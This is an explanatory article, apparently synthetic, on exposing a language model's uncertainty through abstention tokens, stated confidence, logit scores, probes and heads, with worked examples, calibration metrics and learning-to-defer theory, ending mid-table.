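# How a language model's uncertainty can be exposed: in its output vocabulary or in a separate readout

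## Five ways to read a model's uncertainty

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots are language models that developers have trained further so that the likely continuation of a question is a useful answer. Some answers are wrong, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. People who rely on a model therefore want a measure of how likely each answer is to be right. A *readout* is any procedure that turns the model's computation into such a measure.

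A measure of a model's uncertainty can come from two places. An *in-vocabulary signal* is uncertainty expressed in tokens (words and word-parts) that the model generates, such as "I don't know" or "90% sure". A *separate readout* is a score that somebody computes from the model's probabilities or internal states. Three questions matter when choosing between them. The first is which measures stay calibrated after fine-tuning, the further training that makes a general text predictor into a product. A measure is calibrated if, for example, answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The second is which measures a model can game by reporting whatever confidence earns the most reward. The third is which measures remain usable to an *overseer*, the person, program or other model that uses the signal to accept, check, reroute or reject an answer.

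An overseer can also build the rejection into the system. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. In its scheme, the designer supplies a confidence function with values from 0 to 1, and the system abstains when the value is too low. The readouts below could serve as that function.

### From text to a probability for every token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's illustration assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, including an answer to a question, the program picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It then appends that token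 to the text and repeats the computation.

The model computes those probabilities from the text through a stack of layers. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to the vector at every position. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and part comes from a small network that works on each position separately. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a *hidden state*. *Transformers*, a textbook chapter on this architecture, gives 12 layers for a small version of GPT-3 and 96 for the large one, so even a short question produces hundreds or thousands of hidden states.

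At the last layer and the last position the model multiplies the hidden state by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix. The result is one score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

*Transformers* uses "head" for circuitry that engineers add on top of the basic network, and the unembedding step with its softmax is the language modeling head. Other heads can take the same hidden state as input. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

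### One question, five readouts

In this example, a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?", each city's name is a single token, and the numbers are invented. The logits are 1.61 for "Canberra", 1.10 for "Sydney" and 0 for a special token, [IDK], short for "I don't know". All other tokens combined have the same weight as one token with logit 0. The exponentials are about 5, 3, 1 and 1, which sum to 10. So the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to Canberra, 0.30 to Sydney, 0.10 to [IDK] and 0.10 to everything else.

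An *abstention token* is a special token, such as [IDK], that developers train the model to produce or give probability to when it does not know. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add it to the vocabulary with a random starting vector, so it means nothing until training gives it a use. Their illustration is the unfinished sentence "Paris is the capital of". If the model was about to continue with "Germany", [IDK] would be the better output. An overseer can wait for the token to appear in the text. In the Canberra example greedy decoding would never produce it, and sampling would produce it one time in ten. Or the overseer can read its probability directly:

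uncertainty = P([IDK] | question) = 0.10

The probabilities sum to 1, so any probability on [IDK] leaves less for the answers. Removing [IDK] and rescaling the rest raises Canberra from 0.50 to 0.50/0.90, or 0.56, and Sydney to 0.33. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) does the same on multiple-choice tests, where it reports one confidence score after discarding the probability that a model assigns to tokens other than the answer letters. Rescaling preserves the ratio between answers to the same question, but it can reverse the order of answers across questions. If the top answer to another question has 0.45 and [IDK] has 0.40, that answer ranks below Canberra before the removal, 0.45 against 0.50. Afterward it ranks well above, 0.75 against 0.56, even though the model put four times as much probability on "don't know" for that question.

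What [IDK] competes with for probability depends on where it goes. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compares designs with the token before the answer, after it, or in place of it. When [IDK] comes after the answer, it competes with other possible continuations after "Canberra", not with "Canberra" itself.

*Verbalized confidence* is a probability or a phrase of certainty that the model writes about its own answer. The formula is hardly one:

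confidence = number written / 100

A model can be asked to state how confident it is in its answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) sends a further message after the answer, asking the model to reply with only the probability that its guess is correct. A script then extracts the number and drops replies that contain no valid one. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) distinguishes this two-stage form from a one-stage form, in which the model gives its answer and confidence in a single reply. The model can also express its confidence in words. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) assigns each of five words an interval of width 0.2 and uses the midpoint, so the middle word counts as 0.5.

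In the example, the model writes "90%". It generates this the same way it generated "Canberra", as a likely continuation of the text so far. The computation doesn't require the 90% to match the 0.50, so the two agree only if training has made them agree.

A *logit-based score* skips the writing and takes the confidence from the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. The simplest is the probability of the answer token, here 0.50. Longer answers force a choice, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several variants in use. Suppose the model had written its answer in three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, of which only the last names the city. The likelihood of the whole sequence is their product, 0.36. That number shrinks with every extra word, so many researchers average the logarithms instead:

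confidence = exp( (ln 0.8 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.5) / 3 ) = 0.71

The two easy tokens have pulled the score up, although they carry no information about Australia.

Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p summed over the tokens, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the alternatives. If "everything else" counts as one alternative, the example gives H = 1.17, against a maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely options. *From Critic to Confidence* turns entropy into a confidence by dividing it by the maximum and subtracting the result from one, which here gives 0.16. This figure is as correct as the 0.50 computed from the same four probabilities, but it isn't the probability that the answer is right. An overseer has to learn from experience how often answers with a score of 0.16 are right.

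Lin and colleagues raise a deeper objection to this family of scores. Token probabilities express uncertainty about wording, but the overseer wants to know how uncertain the model is about the claim. If a model could name the first US president as "Washington", "George Washington" or "General Washington", the probability splits among the three and each looks doubtful, even if the model would never name anybody else. The Canberra example avoids this problem because it assumes one token per city.

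An *auxiliary head* is a small network attached to the model and trained to predict whether its answer is correct. It takes a hidden state h and returns a single number. With one inner layer the formula is

confidence = σ( w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ )

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the matrix W₁, the vectors w₂ and b₁, and the number b₂. If the sum inside σ is 0.85 for the Australian question, the head outputs 0.70.

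The best-known early head comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). It estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know", separately from the next-token logits, so it takes no probability away from any answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", which made the target two thirds. They trained the whole model along with the head. P(IK) is estimated from the question alone, so it can warn an overseer before the model has written anything. It can also mislead, because a model can be likely to answer correctly without knowing much. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right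 about three times in four if it picked integers at random.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier fitted to hidden states, usually with the model frozen, so that training changes the probe and leaves the model alone. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form:

confidence = σ( w · h + b )

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of the hidden state, and b is a constant. For example, suppose the hidden state had only three entries, (1.0, −0.5, 2.0), with weights (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and b = −0.2. The sum would be 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4, and σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but the calculation is still one weighted sum followed by σ.

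To find w and b, a researcher runs the model on many questions, stores a hidden state for each, marks the answers right or wrong, and fits a logistic regression. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) adds a penalty on large weights and trains a separate probe for every layer, since nobody knows in advance which layer is most informative. The probe must be tested on questions it was not trained on. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) scores each answer with a probe trained without that question.

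Papers distinguish heads from probes in different ways. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* also fits a small network with 128 inner units to the hidden states of a frozen model and calls it a probe. The name matters less than whether the readout is linear and whether the model is trained together with it. A linear probe can only add up weighted entries of the hidden state, so whatever it finds was already there in a simple form, while a network with an inner layer can do some computing of its own. Training the model together with its head can reshape the hidden states to suit the head.

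| Readout | What the overseer reads | Invented value | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstention token | [IDK] in the text, or its probability | 0.10 on "don't know" | in-vocabulary |
| Verbalized confidence | the number in the text | 0.90 | in-vocabulary |
| Logit-based score | probability of "Canberra" | 0.50 (0.56 without [IDK]) | separate |
| Auxiliary head | output of the attached network | 0.70 | separate |
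| Linear probe | σ(w · h + b) | 0.60 | separate |

An overseer who accepts answers scoring 0.65 or higher would accept this one if they used the written confidence or the head, but would send it for checking if they used the logit-based score or the probe. The scores in this example were chosen to differ, but the methods disagree in practice too. The abstention token's 0.10 is not on the same scale as the other scores. Subtracting it from one gives 0.90, but only comparing such scores with outcomes can show whether answers scored 0.90 are right nine times in ten.

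*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods slightly differently, into logit-based scores, confidence in words, auxiliary models, internal states and consistency. Its auxiliary model is a second model that predicts correctness from the text of the answer, whereas an auxiliary head is part of the first model. Consistency means asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. This method needs only text, but it requires running the model repeatedly.

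### Readouts that mix the two kinds

Some procedures ask for uncertainty in words and then read the reply as numbers. The most common is P(True). Kadavath and colleagues show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False, and take the probability of the option "True" without waiting to see which one the model writes. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses the single words and rescales so that the two sum to 1:

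confidence = P(True) / ( P(True) + P(False) )

If the model gives "True" 0.66 and "False" 0.22 when asked about Canberra, the result is 0.75. The method deals with the paraphrase problem because the model judges the answer with a single token, however many ways the answer could be phrased.

The written percentage allows the same treatment. A model that writes "90%" has picked a 9 and then a 0, and the alternatives to those digits had probabilities as well. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, weight every possible digit by its probability:

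confidence in percent = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

For example, the tens digit might be 9 with probability 0.6, 8 with 0.3 and 7 with 0.1, and the units digit 0 with 0.6 and 5 with 0.4. The tens digit then contributes 85 and the units digit 2, so the readout is 87%, although the text still shows 90%. The formula treats the two digits as independent, although the units digit's probabilities depend on the tens digit. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this approximation because the services through which most people use these models return the units digit's probabilities only for the tens digit actually written.

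This problem does not arise when a whole number such as 87 is a single token. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies softmax to only the logits of the 101 tokens from 0 to 100, which gives a full probability distribution over confidence levels. Lin and colleagues had earlier averaged over the five most probable confidence tokens. Reading the probability of [IDK] before the token appears is also one of these hybrid methods.

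Like any logit-based score, a hybrid requires the overseer to have access to token probabilities. These probabilities reflect what the model is inclined to write about itself, so any training that changes what it writes about its confidence can change them too. A probe or a head isn't directly linked to the written words in this way, but it depends on hidden states, which further training can also change.

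### What counts as a good measure

The correct answer is Canberra, so the written 90% looks like the best of the five readouts. But a model that wrote "90%" after every answer would look just as good on this question. Judging a readout requires testing it on many questions with known answers and measuring two separate properties.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and frequency. Lin and colleagues express perfect calibration as a conditional probability: for every p from 0 to 1, answers with confidence p are right with probability p. *Discrimination* is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and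 a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged, even though calibrated confidences would then be too low.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

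ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × | accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin |

The choice of bins affects the ECE. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins, while *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

A worse problem is that a useless forecaster can get a perfect ECE. If a model is right on 70% of questions and a forecaster gives 70% confidence every time, all the answers fall in one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is 0. But the forecaster doesn't help an overseer decide which answers to check. This shows up in the AUROC, which is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

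The *Brier score* measures both faults in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster who always says 70% is off by 0.3 on right answers and 0.7 on wrong ones, so the score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Where does the 0.21 come from? *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) recalls a decomposition from weather forecasting, which it credits to Murphy (1973) and later authors:

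Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error computed with squared gaps instead of absolute ones. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy, so it is higher when a forecaster separates easy cases from hard ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and the model. It equals a(1 − a) for accuracy a, or 0.21 at 70% accuracy. The constant forecaster has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score equals the uncertainty term.

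Two more invented forecasters for the same model show how the parts change. A sorting forecaster assigns 90% to half of the questions and 50% to the other half, and the model is right at exactly those rates. An inflated forecaster sorts the questions the same way but assigns 99% and 89% instead.

| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
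| Always 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sorting (90% / 50%) | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Inflated (99% / 89%) | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The inflated forecaster has the worst Brier score of the three but ties for the best AUROC. An overseer who can compare its figures with past outcomes would still prefer it to the constant forecaster, because relabelling 99% as 90% and 89% as 50% is enough to correct it. Relabelling can't help the constant forecaster, because it gives every answer the same number.

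The Brier score has one more property that ECE lacks. It is a *proper scoring rule*: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. Suppose an answer has a chance η of being right and the forecaster states p. The expected score is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

The last term does not depend on p, so the only way to lower the score is to bring p closer to η. With a true chance of 0.6, stating 60% has an expected score of 0.24, while stating 90% has 0.33. Li and colleagues build their training method on this property. ECE offers no such incentive, because a forecaster who knows that some answers are much more likely to be correct than others can still score 0 by stating the average accuracy for every answer.

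None of these measures shows what a readout responds to. Xia and colleagues simulated a forecaster that uses only the difficulty of each question and ignores the answer, so it would give "Sydney" the same confidence as "Canberra". It still reached an ECE of 0.01, an AUROC of 0.83 and a Brier score of 0.17.

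## What theory says about an extra "don't know" output and a separate score

An overseer with a confidence score still has to decide how low the score must be to reject an answer. C. K. Chow published the standard rule for this decision in 1970.

Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 100, and sending the question to a person for checking carries a loss of 35. If the answer has probability η of being right, accepting it has an expected loss of 100(1 − η), so accepting is better when 100(1 − η) < 35, or η > 0.65. The overseer in the Canberra example, who accepted scores of 0.65 or higher, acted as if these were the losses. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general form. If an error carries a loss of 1 and abstaining carries a loss of c, the best policy is to answer only when the most probable answer has a probability above 1 − c.

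Chow's rule assumes η is known, but an overseer has only a readout. The model in the example wrote "90%", but if answers of that kind are right only half the time, accepting one costs 50 on average, while checking it costs 35.

However, the rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above the threshold. At c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the difference between 0.88 and 0.96 has no effect on the decision. A yes-or-no output can therefore be optimal for one set of costs. An [IDK] in the text is such an output, and training fixes the costs it reflects. If the price of checking falls from 35 to 10, the threshold rises to 0.90, and an overseer needs the probability, not just the token, to apply the new threshold.

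### Deferral as one more class

Most of the theory of an extra output concerns classifiers that either choose one of K labels or pass the case to a human expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) considers systems such as one that either reads a chest X-ray or leaves it to a radiologist. The best policy is to defer when the expert's chance e of being right on that case is at least as high as the probability of the classifier's top label.

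To learn this policy, Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to the K labels and put all K + 1 through one softmax. Each training example comes with the correct label and the expert's label. The loss is

loss = −log q(correct label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

where q is the softmax output. On a given input, let η_y be the true probability of label y. The expected loss is then

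−Σ η_y log q_y − e log q(defer)

The weights η_y sum to 1, so all the weights together sum to 1 + e. A weighted sum of −log q is smallest when each q is proportional to its weight, which gives

q_y = η_y / (1 + e)  and  q(defer) = e / (1 + e)

For example, if two labels have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and an expert is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. The largest is "defer", which is the correct decision because 0.8 is more than 0.6. Dividing all three values by their sum, 1.8, doesn't change their order, so minimizing this loss also gives the best decisions, a property statisticians call consistency.

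If p is the output for "defer", the expert's accuracy is e = p/(1 − p). Here, 0.44/0.56 gives about 0.8 again. Since e cannot exceed 1, p should never exceed one half. But softmax allows any value up to 1, and a trained network can easily produce p = 0.6. The formula then gives an impossible accuracy of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. At the optimum, p would never exceed 0.43, but the trained network's p exceeded 0.5 on 39.4% of the test images. Rounding accuracy estimates above 1 down to 1 left an ECE of 7.58%, because an expert with 75% accuracy was still estimated to be 100% accurate. Using p itself as the estimate was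 worse, with ECEs above 30%.

### Giving the score its own output

Verma and Nalisnick's repair was to drop the shared softmax. In their one-vs-all design each of the K + 1 outputs answers a separate yes-or-no question through its own σ. The output for the expert learns only whether the expert was right, and its value estimates e directly:

e = σ( score for "defer" )

This always lies between 0 and 1. On the same simulation, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 3.01%, and accuracy was comparable or better across tasks ranging from hate speech detection to skin lesion classification. The drawback is that the label outputs no longer sum to 1, and only the top label's value serves as a probability.

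Was softmax really at fault? Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the trouble to symmetry. They proved that if such a loss treats all K + 1 outputs interchangeably, the accuracy estimate it yields has no upper bound, with or without softmax. The labels do compete with one another, because only one can be correct. The expert's accuracy doesn't compete with them, because a radiologist can be 90% reliable on an image about which the classifier is also 90% sure. Cao and colleagues therefore apply softmax to the K labels alone and compute the deferral score as

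exp(defer) / ( sum of exp over all K + 1 outputs − largest exp among the labels )

The result cannot exceed 1, and it is larger than the top label's probability exactly when "defer" has the highest logit. On ImageNet-16H, a set of images labeled by people, the ECE of the estimated expert accuracy was 22.9% with the original loss, 11.6% with one-vs-all and 8.1% with the new loss. Classifiers trained with the original loss also deferred too much. In a CIFAR-100 simulation with an expert who was 75% accurate on 60 of the 100 classes, the classifier trained with the original loss kept 60% of the images and the error was 24.1%. With the new loss, the classifier kept 93% and the error was 22.5%.

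A shared softmax distorts the label probabilities more when there are several experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at the optimum, the shared softmax divides every probability by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. For the same image, a label of probability 0.6 appears as 0.33 with one 80% accurate expert and as 0.18 with three identical ones. The paper proposes a softmax head for the labels and a separate σ head for each expert, and proves that the optimum of this design recovers both sets of probabilities exactly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the design did better than the original loss in all 36 matched comparisons. The heads can share one underlying network, as in a language model with an auxiliary head, where softmax gives the token probabilities and σ gives the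 chance of being right.

### When the model has to judge itself

If a system built on a language model sends hard questions to a person or a stronger model, e means the same as in the X-ray case. But when a model outputs an [IDK] token, usually no expert answers the question instead, so the loss needs something else in place of e.

One candidate is a fixed cost. Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general loss, which weights each output by how much it saves compared with the worst option. If a wrong answer costs 1, a right one 0 and abstaining c, the correct label has weight 1 and abstention has weight 1 − c. The same derivation as before gives

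q(abstain) = (1 − c) / (2 − c)

With c = 0.35, the abstention output is 0.65/1.65, or 0.39, for every input. A label of probability η has output η/1.65, so the classifier abstains when the most probable label has η below 0.65, which is exactly Chow's rule. But because the abstention output is constant, an overseer can't learn from it how uncertain the model is about a particular question. All of that information is in the probabilities of the answers.

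Training can instead vary the weight on [IDK] from question to question, as Cohen and colleagues do when they split the target between [IDK] and the right answer. If the answer has weight 1 − u and [IDK] has weight u, the weights sum to 1 and the optimum is P([IDK]) = u, without the e/(1 + e) distortion. An overseer therefore needs to know which loss was used in training to interpret the token's probability as a number.

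Two of the theory's assumptions fit language models badly. The theory assumes that an expert's recorded answers stay the same during training, but a model's own errors change as it learns, so a training target based on them changes too. The derivations also assume one label per answer, but a free-text answer can be phrased in many ways.

A separate correctness score depends less on these assumptions. The model's answer, like an expert's, is either right or wrong, and a σ output trained on these outcomes with a proper scoring rule is optimal when it equals the true probability that the answer is right. The logarithmic loss, which pretraining applies to the next token, is one such rule. The proof still concerns only the optimum, and trained networks can end up well away from it, as the 39.4% on CIFAR-10 shows.

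### Networks trained to select

Mozannar and Sontag offer a reasonable argument for still building abstention into the classifier. They imagine two groups of cases that a simple linear classifier cannot fit at once, and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained before the deferral rule is added would be fitted to both groups and probably fail on both. If the classifier and the rule are trained together, the classifier can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

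Researchers in selective classification have tried to get a similar benefit without an expert. Their networks answer only a chosen share of cases, called the coverage, and they measure the error on that share. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), SelectiveNet (2019) was the first to change the network's architecture for this purpose. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes its three heads, which sit on a shared network. One predicts the label, and a selection head produces a score between 0 and 1 for whether to answer. The third also learns to predict the label, using every example, so that the shared layers don't overfit to the cases that are easy for the network.

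*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses an extra class instead and treats the outputs as bets on a horse race. The network divides one unit of money between the labels and a reserve. Money on the correct label pays out at fixed odds, the reserve keeps its value, and training maximizes the average logarithm of the money the network ends up with. With two labels and a payout of 1.5 times the bet, if the top label has probability 0.9, the best division is 0.7 on that label and 0.3 in reserve. If it has probability 0.6, the best choice is to reserve everything. This abstention output therefore varies with the input, unlike the constant above, but it isn't the probability of error. In the first case it is 0.3 while the probability of error is 0.1, and it equals 1 whenever the top label's probability is below two thirds.

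These networks improved on earlier ones, but the selection outputs may explain little of the improvement. Researchers kept the trained image classifiers, ignored the selection head or abstention class, and ranked the images by ordinary class probability instead. Results improved significantly at every coverage and on every dataset they tried, with no extra computation. This suggests that the special training had produced a better classifier, whose class probabilities predicted its mistakes better than the selection outputs did.

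A later benchmark supports this less strongly. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes SelectiveNet and Self-Adaptive Training, another method with an abstention class, and scores each in both ways. On one of its datasets, the errors at 90% coverage were:

| Training method | Error using its own selection output | Error using the class probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
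| Self-Adaptive Training | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| Self-Adaptive Training with an entropy term | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| SelectiveNet | 7.1% | 6.8% |
| SelectiveNet with an entropy term | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary classifier | none | 6.4% |

Each figure has a margin of about half a percentage point, so most of these differences could be noise. At 95% coverage, using the class probability again helped Self-Adaptive Training (8.1% against 8.7%) but made SelectiveNet very slightly worse. In the table, the special outputs have no visible advantage over an ordinary classifier's probabilities.

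*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* identifies a weakness in softmax probabilities, which is that they are sensitive to the scale of the logits. Suppose one input has a top logit of 1 and a single rival at 0, while another has a top logit of 1.5 and four rivals at 0. Softmax gives the top labels 0.73 and 0.53. If a network produced the same logits four times as large, the values would be 0.98 and 0.99, so the second input would now score higher, although neither predicted label had changed. The paper proposes scores based on margins between the raw logits. One such margin is the gap between the top logit and its nearest rival, which is 1 for the first input and 1.5 for the second. Multiplying both by four keeps their order. A language model's logit-based scores go through the same softmax, so they have the same problem.

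### A proper loss for a written percentage

Verbalized confidence needs a different treatment, because the output is a choice among tokens. A model that writes "67%" has selected one token, and ordinary training would treat "66%" as just as wrong as "3%". Li and colleagues designed the loss in ConfTuner to take account of the distance. After the model has answered, they take its probabilities q_i for the confidence tokens 0 to N and compute

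loss = Σ q_i (y − i/N)²

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the Brier score that the model would receive on average if it drew its confidence token at random from q. Li and colleagues call it the tokenized Brier score.

They prove that the loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the token nearest to the true chance of being right. For an answer with true chance η, token i has an expected Brier score of (i/N − η)² + η(1 − η). The expected loss is the average of these scores weighted by the probabilities q_i, so moving probability from a worse token to a better one always lowers it.

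Writing m for the average confidence under q, the expected loss can also be split up as

(m − η)² + variance of q + η(1 − η)

The loss penalizes spread even when the average is right. Suppose η is 0.67 and the model divides its probability equally between 57 and 77. The average is 67, but the variance adds 0.01 to the loss. Putting all the probability on 67 removes that penalty.

This limits what an overseer can learn from the token probabilities. A model may give an answer a 50% chance because it understands the odds perfectly, as with a coin toss, or because it has no idea how reliable the answer is. A model trained to the optimum puts all its probability on "50" in both cases. The spread over confidence tokens then carries no information, and the probability-weighted average of the confidence levels is the same number the model writes in its text. A real model will keep some spread because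 training stops short of the optimum, but nothing in the loss makes that spread measure how uncertain the model is about its stated confidence.

Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Training needed 2,000 questions with one answer each and took four minutes on four processors. They then tested on HotpotQA and four other sets covering trivia, mathematics, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions. Averages over the five were:

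| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

These gains are real but uneven. On HotpotQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04, while Qwen's fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, though both had trained on questions of that kind. The theorem describes the minimum of the loss but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Calibration also depends on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics instead, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23.

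ConfTuner's confidence scores can be used to choose which answers a stronger model should revise. When GPT-4o revised the 100 to 400 answers with the lowest confidence, accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher with ConfTuner's scores than with the untrained model's scores for the same number of revisions. Llama trained with ConfTuner could also rate GPT-4o's answers, with an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

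ConfTuner's advantage over P(True), which reads the probability of the word "True", is mostly in calibration. On Llama, the average ECE was 0.11 for ConfTuner and 0.34 for P(True), but their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.674 and 0.669. On trivia questions P(True) ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.77 against ConfTuner's 0.68. Relabelling its scores could correct much of P(True)'s miscalibration, so the gap in ECE overstates the practical difference.

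Li and colleagues also compared ConfTuner with a separate linear classifier on the last hidden state, with the same dimensions as the model's output layer. They trained the classifier while keeping the model frozen. It reached an average AUROC of 0.63 from a random start and 0.66 when it started from the model's own embedding table, against 0.67 for ConfTuner. They attribute the difference to ConfTuner changing the model itself, which can bring information about confidence into the final hidden state, while the classifier has to use what is already there. The gap between the better classifier and ConfTuner is small, and this experiment doesn't separate the benefit of writing the confidence as a number from the benefit of training more of the network.

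The frozen model also kept its answers, but Llama's accuracy fell after ConfTuner training, from 36% to 33% on HotpotQA and from 71% to 67% on StrategyQA, the implicit reasoning set. The tokenized Brier score doesn't reward correct answers, and this theorem doesn't cover the incentives created by a reward that combines correctness with confidence.

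## Experiments that train the model to state its uncertainty

ConfTuner (Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the probabilities of the confidence tokens from 0 to 100, and it needs questions with known answers. IDK-tuning (Cohen and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to signal uncertainty using only ordinary text. It continues the model's pretraining with an altered target. Ordinary pretraining puts all of the target's weight on the token that actually comes next in the text. IDK-tuning moves part of that weight to the [IDK] token whenever the model gives some other token the highest probability.

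### Learning [IDK] from ordinary text

The loss for such a token is

loss = −(1 − λ) log P(gold) − λ log P([IDK])

and the share λ that moves to [IDK], the uncertainty factor, is

λ = Π × ( 1 − P(gold) / P(most probable token) )

Cohen and colleagues set Π, the maximum value of λ, at 0.5. Suppose the model gives the gold token a probability of 0.2 and its most probable token 0.5. The ratio is 0.4, so λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, and the target becomes 0.7 on the gold token and 0.3 on [IDK]. If the gold token is already the most probable, λ is 0. In that case, the loss is the ordinary one plus a penalty, −log(1 − P([IDK])), which pushes the probability of [IDK] down.

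Despite its name, λ measures how far the gold token's probability falls below that of the most likely token, which isn't quite the same as uncertainty. If the model gives a wrong token 0.90 and the gold token 0.01, λ is 0.49. If the model is guessing almost at random and gives the wrong token 0.02 and the gold token 0.01, λ is 0.25. So a confident mistake moves more weight to [IDK] than a near-random guess does.

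With the cap at one half, [IDK] never has more weight than the gold token in any single example. It can still become the model's output because its weight adds up across examples, while the rest is split among many gold tokens. Suppose a sentence calls for a name, and the model correctly gives one name a probability of 0.10 and 90 other names 0.01 each. Nine times out of ten, the gold token is one of the 90, and λ is then 0.45. On average, the target has 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41, on [IDK] and only 0.10 on the leading name.

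The same arithmetic applies when many continuations would be equally good and there is no fact to know. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest restricting the method to tokens such as names. When they tested the trained model on summarization, they had it ignore [IDK] because the token was likely to appear somewhere in a long text.

In their main experiment, they trained Mistral-7B on about a billion tokens and tested it on completing factual sentences. Precision is the share of the model's answers that were right, and recall is the share of all questions that it answered correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. One baseline abstains when the first token's probability falls below a tuned threshold. Another, based on semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and abstains unless more than half fall into one group.

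| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | TriviaQA F1 | PopQA precision | PopQA recall | PopQA F1 |
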